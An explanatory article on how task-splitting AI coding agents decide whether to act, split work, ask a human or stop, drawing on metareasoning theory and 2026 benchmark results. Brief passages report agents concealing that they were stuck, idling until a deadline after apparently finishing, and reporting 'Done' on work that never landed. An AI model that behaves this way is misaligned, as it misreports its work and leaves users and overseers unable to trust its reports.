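# When a task-splitting AI agent should stop, split further or ask a human

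## The choice an agent faces at each subtask

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. Some agents, called decomposing agents, can also write out part of their task as an instruction and start another agent, often a copy of themselves, to do it. The agents they start are called subagents. Subagents may start their own subagents, so one user request can lead to many separate runs. In each run, the agent has to decide whether to do its piece of work, split it further, ask a person, or hand it back undone.

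A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long jobs fill that window with search results, test logs and error messages. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, this clutter can bury useful information and make the model less reliable. An agent can reduce the clutter by giving a subtask to a subagent, which works in a fresh window and returns a summary. Subagents can also work on independent subtasks at the same time. However, splitting requires extra computation, and each summary loses some of what the subagent found.

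### One bug and its tree

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, includes an example in which an application's settings window fails to save. The suggested instruction splits the job among three agents. One reproduces the failure in a browser, another traces the code responsible, and the third makes the smallest working fix once the cause is clear.

The root of this job's execution tree is the original request, and below it are three subtasks: reproduce, trace and fix. Suppose the tracing agent finds that the fault could be in either the page or the server behind it, and assigns a subagent to search each one. The tree now has six nodes on three levels. Four of them are leaves, where an agent does the work directly: reproducing the failure, searching the page code, searching the server code and writing the fix. The tree shows who handed work to whom, but not the order of work. The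 fix has to wait for the tracing, although the two are on the same level.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) draw the tree the same way in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, with one running agent per node. Agents build the tree as they work by calling a launch function, and the researchers limit only its depth and the number of steps each agent may take.

When the tracing agent receives its subtask, it has four options. It can act, by reading the code and writing the report itself. It can split the subtask, as described above. It can escalate by asking a human a question, for example if the code contains two half-built ways of storing settings and only the developer knows which one the team meant to keep. Or it can give up, returning the subtask unfinished and saying so. The agent faces this choice again as the work goes on. It may act for twenty minutes, discover that the job is bigger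 than it looked and split it then, or it may ask one question and carry on with the answer.

When an agent gives up on a subtask, its parent agent can still try again, divide the work differently or ask the user. An agent that conceals that it is stuck leaves the parent with a wrong result to build on. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In 45% of the failures that the paper classed under alignment, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

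### What "stop" can mean

People who say that an agent should know when to stop may have any of three decisions in mind.

An agent can stop thinking and answer, as when the tracing agent has been weighing two suspect functions and settles on one. Whether it should have thought longer depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from a little more reasoning, minus a penalty for the time and compute it uses.

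An agent can also stop splitting and do the subtask itself. The subtask then becomes a leaf in the task tree, and the agent may work on it for hours.

Finally, an agent can stop work and return whatever it has, finished or not. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured when agents stop by adding an instruction to 222 tasks to work for a full set period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of its runs on the longest period set for each task, typically after about 30% of the time. Much of that is reasonable, because many of the tasks have a natural end. But it also stopped after 61 of the requested 150 minutes on an optimisation problem where there was always more to gain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far better at working for the requested time, though in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then put itself to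 sleep until the time was up. A run's length is therefore poor evidence of when the agent stopped working.

### Four ways to choose badly

An agent that stops too early often appears to have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the code of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where search results had to include a certain identifier. The coding agent added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches, then stopped. A different function builds the output and omits that field, so users would never have seen the identifier. The patch failed, but a reviewing agent on the same underlying model had put its chance of being correct at 85%. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, noticed the missing step and put the chance at 25%.

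Splitting a task too far wastes effort and scatters knowledge across subagents. Suppose the settings bug comes down to one wrong line in one file. If an agent gives the search to one subagent, the reading to another and the fix to a third, each has to learn the task afresh, and the one that writes the fix knows the code only from another subagent's summary. OpenAI warns that allowing deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", with higher cost and longer waits. Careless training could also teach an agent to split too far. In some experiments, Gandhi and colleagues gave their agents a bonus for delegated subtasks that succeeded. They based it on the share of successes rather than the number, so as not to reward an agent simply for starting more subagents.

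We cannot yet rely on models to choose how they plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared four planning methods. Dividing the task into subgoals worked best on software bugs, while trying several complete plans and keeping the best one worked best on simulated household tasks. For every pairing of model and benchmark, letting the model choose its method worked less well than using the best single method on every task.

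Trinh and colleagues provide an example of asking too seldom. They took well-specified programming and database tasks and removed or blurred information that the agent needed. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An agent that picks its own cut-off will write a valid query and report a number without any error, so the user has no sign that the agent guessed. This is a missed escalation, meaning that the agent acted when it would have been better to ask.

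The opposite fault is needless escalation, where the agent asks although acting would have been better. Trinh and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that, on a task with five such gaps, asks its user fifty questions and fills four of the gaps. They reasonably argue that asking fifty questions per task makes the agent slower than manual work. Counting only the gaps filled would overrate this agent, because it fills 80% of them but wastes 46 of its 50 questions.

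### The quantities behind the choice

Four quantities decide whether acting or asking is the better bet, and they need fixed names.

- *p*, the success estimate, is the agent's probability that its own result will be correct.
- *q*, human reliability, is the probability that the human's answer leads to a correct result.
- *L*, the error loss, is what a wrong final result costs.
- *c*, the asking cost, is what one request to a human costs, in the same unit as *L*.

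The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* if the agent acts and *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* if it asks. The escalation threshold is the success estimate *p* at which the two losses are equal. Below it, asking has the lower expected loss.

All four quantities are hard to estimate. *q* is below 1 because people misread questions, don't know the answer, or give a good answer that the agent then misapplies. *L* depends on whether anybody catches the error before it does harm. *c* includes the time spent waiting for a reply as well as the person's own time. According to Vaughan (2026), Codex's original question tool halts the agent's turn until the developer replies, and OpenAI first offered a version in September 2026 that lets the agent keep working.

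*p* is the only quantity the agent has to supply itself. Kaddour and colleagues define it as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a given task, given the information available at the time, so it can change as the work proceeds. More information does not necessarily improve the agent's estimate. In one of their tasks, a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before any work began and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

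*p* should be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the results to which a calibrated agent gives 80%, about 80% are correct. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Two agents face the same 100 subtasks, and each would get 70 right without asking a human. A wrong result carries a loss of 100 and a question a loss of 10, and the human's answer leads to a correct result 95% of the time. Asking then has an expected loss of 10 + 5 = 15 per subtask.

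| Agent | Stated *p* | Subtasks | Correct if it acts | Choice | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 50 | 45 | acts | 500 |
| Calibrated | 50% | 50 | 25 | asks | 750 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 100 | 70 | acts | 3,000 |

The overconfident agent estimates that it loses 5 per subtask by acting. Since this is less than 15, it never asks. It loses 3,000 in total, while the calibrated agent loses 1,250, although both are equally good at the work.

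Calibration is not quite enough, however. A perfectly calibrated agent could give every subtask a 70% chance of success. Acting would then have an expected loss of 30, so the agent would ask about all 100 subtasks and lose 1,500. That is far less than the overconfident agent loses, but the agent still asks unnecessary questions because its estimates do not separate the subtasks it will get right from those it will get wrong.

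Real agents have had both problems. On 100 software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished patches and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of patches were correct, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%. Statistically rescaling the GPT estimates nearly removed the gap between stated and observed rates. But rescaling does not change how the patches rank, and GPT's ranking was little better than chance. Given one correct and one failed patch, it rated the correct one higher about 58% of the time.

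Those models date from around the start of 2026, and the newer ones differ a good deal. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of the newer models a short quiz on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, stating 97.8 and getting 84.3% right, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3 and getting 97.1% right. Matching averages are weaker evidence than calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy at each level. The quiz is also an easier test than a decomposing agent faces, because the agent needs a usable *p* in the middle of a long job. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents stated an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

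### The choice in deployed agents

Coding agents on the market already have most or all of these options. In March 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, listed subagent features in several competing products. By default, subagents in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can start others up to three layers below the main conversation. A subagent at that limit can't split its task further, so it does the work itself. OpenAI's Codex at first started subagents only when explicitly asked. According to OpenAI's later documentation, ChatGPT at its highest setting, Ultra, delegates without being asked when parallel work would make the result notably faster or better.

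Anthropic distinguishes Claude Code's requests for permission, for example to delete files, from its clarifying questions, which it asks through a separate tool when a task has several valid approaches. Permission rules largely determine when it requests permission, and only the clarifying questions depend on the agent noticing that it lacks something.

Subagents can't use that second route. Claude Code passes their permission requests on to the user but doesn't give them the question tool. A subagent three layers down that encounters the undefined term "quick pit stop" can get a human's approval to run its query, but it can't ask that human directly what "quick" means. It has to guess, or send the question up the tree and rely on the agents above it to pass it on.

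## What one more computation is worth

An agent that already has a possible answer can use it or spend more effort improving it. Researchers studied this choice long before language models, mostly in programs that played board games or planned routes. They call the problem metareasoning, which means reasoning about how long to reason and what to reason about. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), two papers from 1968 first treated it as a problem in decision theory, one of them with chess programs in mind. Russell and Wefald developed the idea into a general theory, rational metareasoning, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

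In this theory, a computation uses time, electricity or tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), and its only possible benefit is a better final choice by the agent.

### The formula

Write *b* for the agent's current beliefs about its options, and *U*(*b*) for the expected utility of the option that looks best given those beliefs. A computation *x* costs *k* and changes the beliefs to *b′*. The agent can't know *b′* beforehand, but it can average over the possible results. If it had to act straight after *x*, the value of *x* would be

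VOC₁(*x*, *b*) = E[*U*(*b′*)] − *U*(*b*) − *k*

where E stands for the average. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, call this the myopic value of computation. The full value, VOC, allows the agent to carry on computing after *x* for as long as that pays. It is the expected improvement from the best sequence of computations that starts with *x*, minus the cost of that whole sequence. An ideal agent always performs the computation with the highest VOC, and acts once no computation has a positive one.

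Suppose the agent repairing the settings window has two candidate fixes. A failed repair counts as a loss of 100, and reading one more file counts as a loss of 5. Fix A has a 60% chance of working. Fix B has a 50% chance, but reading the file would change that to 80% or 20%, with equal probability. If the agent acts now, it chooses A, with an expected loss of 40. If it reads the file first, half the time it will switch to B, with an expected loss of 20, and half the time it will stay with A, with an expected loss of 40. The average is 30, which is 10 less than if it acts now. Subtracting the 5 for reading the file leaves a net value of 5.

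Now suppose reading the file could only change B's chance to 55% or 45%. The agent would learn something about B but would choose A either way, so reading would have a value of −5.

Subtracting a single cost *k* is a simplification. It assumes that the cost depends only on how long the computation takes, whichever action the agent then chooses (Liu 1999, *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizing a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book). That assumption fails when delay makes some options worse more than others, for instance if the only developer who could answer a question goes home at six.

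### Stopping as an action

Hay and colleagues describe the whole process of thinking as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing step by step under uncertainty. In their metalevel decision process, a state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far, which fixes its beliefs. In each state the agent can perform one of the remaining computations or stop. Each computation brings a reward of −*k* and leads to a new state, with a probability that follows from the agent's current beliefs. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of the best-looking option. If *N* is the number of computations performed, the agent is maximising

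E[−*kN* + utility of the best-looking option at the end].

Stopping therefore has a payoff, which may be large, but its *value of computation* (VOC) is zero because VOC measures improvement over acting now, which is what stopping means.

The value of a computation also depends on options it gives no information about. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. Checking either one reduces the agent's total reward by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should check the first option before the second. If it is 1, the agent should start with the second, because it can fall back on the third if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. No score assigned to each computation separately can reproduce this switch. For a coding agent, the fallback might be asking a human,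 so having someone to ask changes which checks are worth making.

### A worked example

In this invented example, three successive attempts at a subtask raise an agent's success estimate *p* from 0.60 to 0.72, 0.78 and then 0.81. The error loss *L* is 100 and each attempt costs 5. For simplicity, the agent knows these numbers in advance.

| Further attempts | *p* | Expected error loss | Spent on attempts | Total | Gain from last attempt |
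|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 0.72 | 28 | 5 | 33 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 19 | 15 | 34 | 3 |

The agent should stop after the step to 0.78, since the next attempt would cost 5 and gain 3. The first attempt has a myopic value of 12 − 5 = 7, but its full value is 8 because it allows a second attempt with a net gain of 1.

The value of one more computation depends on the expected *rise* in *p* and on the stakes. The level of *p* matters only because it limits how far *p* can still rise. An agent at 0.60 with no idea how to improve should stop thinking, but an agent at 0.90 that expects its next check to bring it to 0.97 should make the check. If a wrong result would lose 1,000, the third attempt would gain 30 and be well worth making. If it would lose 30, even the first attempt would gain only 3.6, and the agent should act without any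 further attempts. A rule such as "stop when you are 80% sure" leaves out both the expected rise and the stakes.

Hay and colleagues also proved that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the worked example, certain success would save 40 and each attempt costs 5, so the agent should expect to make no more than eight attempts, however they turn out. If the agent wrongly believed that *p* was already 0.95, it would think it had at most 5 left to gain, so another attempt could not seem worth more than it costs. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent stop too early as well as ask too rarely.

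This limit applies to the average, and a single run can exceed it. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate it as often as it likes. The agent needs to track only the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue whenever the difference is −1, 0 or 1. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, and each time the difference returns to 0, the agent has the same reason to continue as it had at the start. It may use more computation than the decision was worth without making a mistake at any step, because the computation it has already used should not affect what it does next. However, the probability of a very long run falls exponentially with its length.

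In practice *k* is often what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. Hay and colleagues tested this in a program that plays Go by simulating thousands of games before each move. Their version stopped when every further simulation seemed worth less than a small fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. Their version also chose better simulations, which probably explains some of that gain. Stopping early helped most with medium budgets. With a small budget it led to poor moves, and with a large one the saved simulations added little. The same reasoning applies to an execution tree with a fixed supply of tokens, where another attempt at one leaf uses tokens that could have gone to a different leaf.

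### When two steps pay only together

Under the myopic rule, the agent calculates VOC₁ for every available step and stops when none is positive. The rule gives the right answer in the worked example because each attempt gains less than the one before. It can fail when returns don't diminish.

Suppose the settings bug has two causes: the page never sends the new value, and the server wouldn't store it anyway. The agent has a crude workaround with *p* = 0.60. Repairing only the page or only the server leaves *p* at 0.60, but repairing both raises it to 0.85. Each repair adds 5 to the total loss, and *L* is again 100. Either repair alone has a value of −5, so the myopic rule stops and accepts an expected loss of 40. Making both repairs would reduce the total expected loss to 25, made up of 10 for the repairs and 15 for the remaining risk of error.

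Callaway and colleagues give a case where the steps only provide information. An emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives and can run simulations of the damage. One simulation may leave too much doubt to justify keeping people in their homes, so the myopic rule would not run it, even though two or more could resolve that doubt.

The myopic rule can stop too early, but Hay and colleagues proved that it never continues when the optimal policy would stop. If a step is worth taking when the agent stops straight after it, being free to continue can't make it less worthwhile. They also proved that stopping is optimal if the myopic rule would stop now and in every state that further computation could lead to. The settings bug doesn't meet this condition, because the second repair has a value of 20 once the first is done.

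How much this lowers performance depends on the problem. In one of Callaway and colleagues' tests, a program could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. It scored 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, minus a penalty for each piece it had gathered. Where the best policy gathered more than one piece, a policy the researchers had trained scored 20% higher on average than the myopic rule. In a test by Hay and colleagues with 25 options, the myopic rule quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so it stopped improving even as the penalty per simulation fell.

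But the rule has also worked well. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald call the assumption behind it "untenable in general", but they used it in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a conventional search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues suggest a compromise called the blinkered policy. It looks ahead over any number of computations, as long as they all concern the same option. A worthless first computation therefore doesn't end the search if later ones on that option make up for it. In the 25-option test, this policy did better than every other method they compared.

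### The best program for the machine

All these rules take computation themselves, and the VOC formula doesn't charge for it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, deal with this by changing what has to be optimal. Instead of looking for the best sequence of computations at each decision, they look for the best program for a given machine. Let *M* be the machine, *𝓛* the set of programs it can run, and *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) the average utility that program *l* achieves on *M* across a range of environments **E**. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

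*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in *𝓛*.

*V* depends on what happens in the world while the program runs. Time spent thinking, or thinking about whether to think, lowers it automatically.

In chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. The standard makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they don't.

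They do find the best program for a simpler machine, one that sorts letters into bins by reading their addresses. It has several reading procedures, each with a known running time and a known average quality. If every second lowers the score by the same amount, the best program always uses the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the time penalty. Say a quick procedure has a quality of 0.80 and takes one second, a slow one has 0.90 and takes five, and the penalty is 0.03 per second. The quick one scores 0.77 and the slow one 0.75, so the best program uses the quick one for every letter. It will misread some smudged addresses that the slow one would have got right, but the machine can't identify those letters in advance, and a procedure for doing so would also take time.

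By the same standard, "make two more attempts, then stop" could be the best available program for a coding agent whose estimates of *p* are too poor to support a more precise rule. It would be right for tasks like the worked example and wrong for many others. Whether it is good overall depends on **E**, the mix of tasks, which somebody has to specify. Even a program that does best on average can do badly on a rare kind of task. The proofs for the mail sorter also cover only programs far simpler than a task-splitting agent, which run ready-made procedures in a fixed order and start afresh with each letter.

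### The regress

If deciding whether to think takes thought, it seems the agent should also ask whether that thought is worthwhile, then whether asking that question is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Lin and colleagues (2015) worked out how serious this problem is in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. Their agent acts in a world that keeps changing while it plans, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment it can either follow its current plan or run its planner for one more step. They proved that making this choice optimally takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. If the planner needs *n* steps, the time needed to choose grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the size of the original problem.

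*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) cites Lin and colleagues' paper as proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than the original problem. The theorem itself only sets an upper limit on how much harder it can be. The stronger claim comes from the paper's discussion, which says that optimal metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem. The agent then has to divide its time between the two, which starts a regress. The method in the proof also runs the planner until it finishes, by which time the agent already has the plan it was deciding whether to look for. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of planning will turn out.

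In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing limited thinking time among several separate tasks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A parent agent with a fixed budget faces a very similar problem. Choosing which of several possible actions to think about is NP-hard, so at least as difficult, even when evaluating each action is extremely simple. These results don't contradict the result of Lin and colleagues, who measured difficulty relative to the planner's running time, which can itself be enormous.

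Sezener concludes that with a good planner, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same answer with more computation, though *some* metareasoning can beat both. He compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, rough adjustments usually work better than a few exact ones. That seems right, and it means the hardness results are an argument against seeking the optimum, but only a weak one against rules that need little computation.

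### Cheaper rules

Lin and colleagues' own method is myopic. Their agent assumes that it will never think again after the current step, so it doesn't have to simulate its future thinking. It repeats the calculation at every step of the task, so if it acts too soon, it can still think later. The method worked well in their experiments. Repeating the calculation protects an agent with many moves left much better than one that stops once it submits its work.

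Worst-case difficulty may also matter little in ordinary cases. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) studied robots that must divide planning time among several possible plans before a deadline. They proved the problem NP-hard but found that a shortcut requiring almost no computing time did nearly as well as a much slower search.

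Another approach is to do the expensive work beforehand and learn a rule that is cheap to apply. Callaway and colleagues start from the fact that the benefit of thinking normally lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of one step followed by action, and the benefit of perfect information. Leaving out a term for perfect information about only part of the problem, their estimate is

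VOC ≈ *w*₁ × (benefit of one step) + *w*₂ × (benefit of perfect information) − *w*₃ × (cost of one step).

Training on many examples sets the weights, which might be 0.5, 0.5 and 2 for the settings bug. Before the first repair, one step alone would gain nothing and certain success would save 40, so the estimate is 0 + 20 − 10 = 10. The agent goes ahead, whereas under the myopic rule it would never have started. After both repairs, certain success would save only 15. If no single step would gain anything more, the estimate is 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and the agent stops.

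With the same weights, the agent would never stop on a task where nothing it does can raise *p* above 0.60, because the estimate would stay at 10. How well a learned rule works depends on how closely its training tasks match the task at hand. In Callaway and colleagues' evidence-gathering test, where the two matched, the learned policy came within about 5% of the optimum at every computation penalty they tried. In a tornado scenario, its better decisions also made up for the time spent on metareasoning.

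Training time rises exponentially with the size of the planning problem, according to Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*. They made larger problems manageable by learning one rule for choosing a goal and another for planning the route to it. Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, trained a rule for choosing simulations in the board game Hex, starting from a standard hand-written rule. The trained rule beat the original when the number of simulations was small. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training method that rewards reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and subtracts a penalty for every token.

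### Work that can stop at any time

Stopping is easiest to manage when the agent always has a usable answer. An anytime algorithm provides one by producing a rough answer quickly and improving it for as long as it runs. Its performance profile shows how good the answer is likely to be after each amount of time.

Russell and Subramanian show why this helps when a deadline is uncertain. In their example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and an agent without an answer by then gets nothing. Running only the best procedure has an expected value of 0.21, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running all three from quickest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25, even though the slowest can never finish in time.

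*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) addresses when to stop such an algorithm and act on its current answer. It uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible moment. For the settings bug, the calculation begins after the first repair, when making the second would gain 25 and cost 5, a net gain of 20. One step earlier, the first repair costs 5 and leads to that 20, so it is worth 15 and the agent should make it. With a performance profile from earlier runs, a designer can do this calculation once and store the results in a table, where the running system can look up whether to continue. Checking how good the current answer is can also take time, so the method decides when to check together with when to stop.

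A coding agent can work like this if it keeps a working version of the program and saves each improvement separately. If it stops halfway through replacing the way an application stores its settings, it may leave the user worse off than before it began. The agent also needs a way to measure how good its current version is. A route planner can add up the length of its route, and a coding agent can run whatever tests exist, but for anything the tests don't cover it has to rely on *p*. If *p* is as inflated as the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected, an agent that follows the stopping table will stop too soon.

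## How language-model agents stop working on a subtask

Most agents stop working on a subtask when the budget runs out, two answers match, the tests pass, a trained predictor gives a high score, or several attempts have failed. These are easier to compute than the value of another step, which few agents calculate. Any of these signals can stop an agent too early or let it run too long.

### A fixed budget

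A budget rule ends the run at a set limit on tokens, steps or money. It is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for how the work is going.

Sometimes a run ends with no answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 16,000 tokens for each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. On 51.2% of the questions, it used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. They suggest showing the model its unfinished reasoning and asking it to commit to an answer, which takes little compute.

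Raising the token limit helps only some runs. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) had 5 million tokens each, and many ran out. When the researchers let those agents continue, some produced much better work. Other agents delivered poor solutions without reaching the limit.

Many agents also stop well short of their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult web-research questions. The model made an average of 13.8 searches with a limit of 30, and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When the software showed the model how many calls it had used and had left, accuracy at the 100-search limit rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. The gain is small, given that results varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

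A decomposing agent also has to divide one budget among several subtasks. *R³-Bench* (2026) tests something similar by giving a model a single budget for a whole set of problems. In the version with tools, the agent sees how much budget remains and must name a problem before working on it, which shows where the budget went. *R³-Bench* concludes that models struggle with shared budgets.

### Two answers that match

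Under an agreement rule, an agent stops when successive answers match. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model solves a problem, then solves it again with its first attempt in view. If the two answers differ, it tries a third time and returns that answer.

The study compared this rule with making a single attempt, splitting the question into sub-questions, and returning the most common answer from five separate attempts. The comparison covered 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five sets of hard questions.

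| Method | Average change in accuracy (points) | Range | Combinations made worse | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until two answers agree | +2.18 | −2.50 to +7.09 | 2 | 2.23 |
| Split into sub-questions | +0.94 | −2.17 to +4.00 | 3 | 4.04 |
| Five attempts and a vote | +5.98 | +0.66 to +13.50 | 0 | 4.85 |

The agreement rule needs at least two calls, so an average of 2.23 means that it stopped after two calls on at least three quarters of the questions. But only 49% of its final answers were right under the study's strict marking, averaged over the 14 combinations. The model's answers therefore agreed but were wrong or blank on more than a quarter of the questions.

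Voting did better partly because it ignores attempts that return no answer. Its gain tended to be larger where single attempts ran out of tokens more often (a correlation of 0.72). The comparison is limited because the methods used different amounts of compute, some question sets had only about 200 items, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The models also answered questions without tools, a much shorter task than most agents do.

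*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a model's consecutive answers agree but are wrong. The problem is to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Dong and colleagues interrupted the model, Qwen3-32B, at seven points and asked for its answer so far. It gave 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The right answer is 109, but a rule that stops the first time two consecutive answers match would return 99, Allen's age today.

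Agreement between two attempts is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers tend to differ. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 subtasks right at the first attempt. If a fresh second attempt repeats 50 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, 93% of the matching answers are right. If the agent sees its first attempt and repeats 57 right answers and 32 wrong ones, only 64% of the matching answers are right. An agent that misread its instructions the first time often misreads them again.

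More refined rules can also stop a model on a wrong answer, because they check whether its answer has settled, not whether it is correct. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) stops when another step barely changes the model's probabilities for the possible answers. *ESTAR* (2026) treats a stopping point as safe if the early answer matches the one the model gives after reasoning to the end.

### Tests and verifiers

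A coding agent can stop when the project's tests pass, but the tests may not cover everything the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository, so the changes never reached the pull request.

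When no test exists, a model can verify the answer. In a system by Liu and colleagues, the model marks each condition in a question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to check. The agent then accepts the answer, investigates further or changes approach, depending on the verdict and the remaining budget.

But model verifiers can be poor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best judge could tell a successful run from one that falsely claimed success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of success, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached over 80% on unfamiliar tasks. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may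 do better.

The quality of the verifier determines whether further attempts are any use. Say each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. Five independent attempts will include a right answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but an agent that picks one of the five at random still succeeds only 30% of the time. Now suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

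(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%.

More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they never raise this figure. A verifier that accepted only 5% of wrong answers would raise the figure to 89%. Attempts by the same model also share mistakes, so even the 83% is optimistic.

Brown and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. The share of problems that at least one attempt solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude, but the results of methods for selecting an answer, such as majority voting, levelled off after several hundred attempts.

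### A learned estimate that more reasoning won't help

An early attempt to train models to stop well came from De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. They adapted the value of computation into a score for a whole chain of reasoning:

score = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of giving the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. The model generated four chains of reasoning for each training question. The researchers trained it on the chains that scored above that question's average, and repeated the process for five rounds in total. The finished model has only learned to imitate reasoning that scored well, and doesn't calculate the score as it works.

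The researchers tested two small Llama models on science, common-sense, arithmetic and logic questions. The models wrote 23–32% fewer tokens than under an older method that rewarded only correct answers, with similar or slightly higher accuracy. The smaller model learned to adapt, writing half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones. The larger one cut its reasoning by about 31% on both, so it had mostly learned to reason less regardless of difficulty. The researchers didn't test agents, whose training would also have to penalize tool calls.

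Several later methods leave the model unchanged and train a separate predictor to monitor it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a simple classifier uses the model's internal activations at each step to estimate whether more reasoning is needed.

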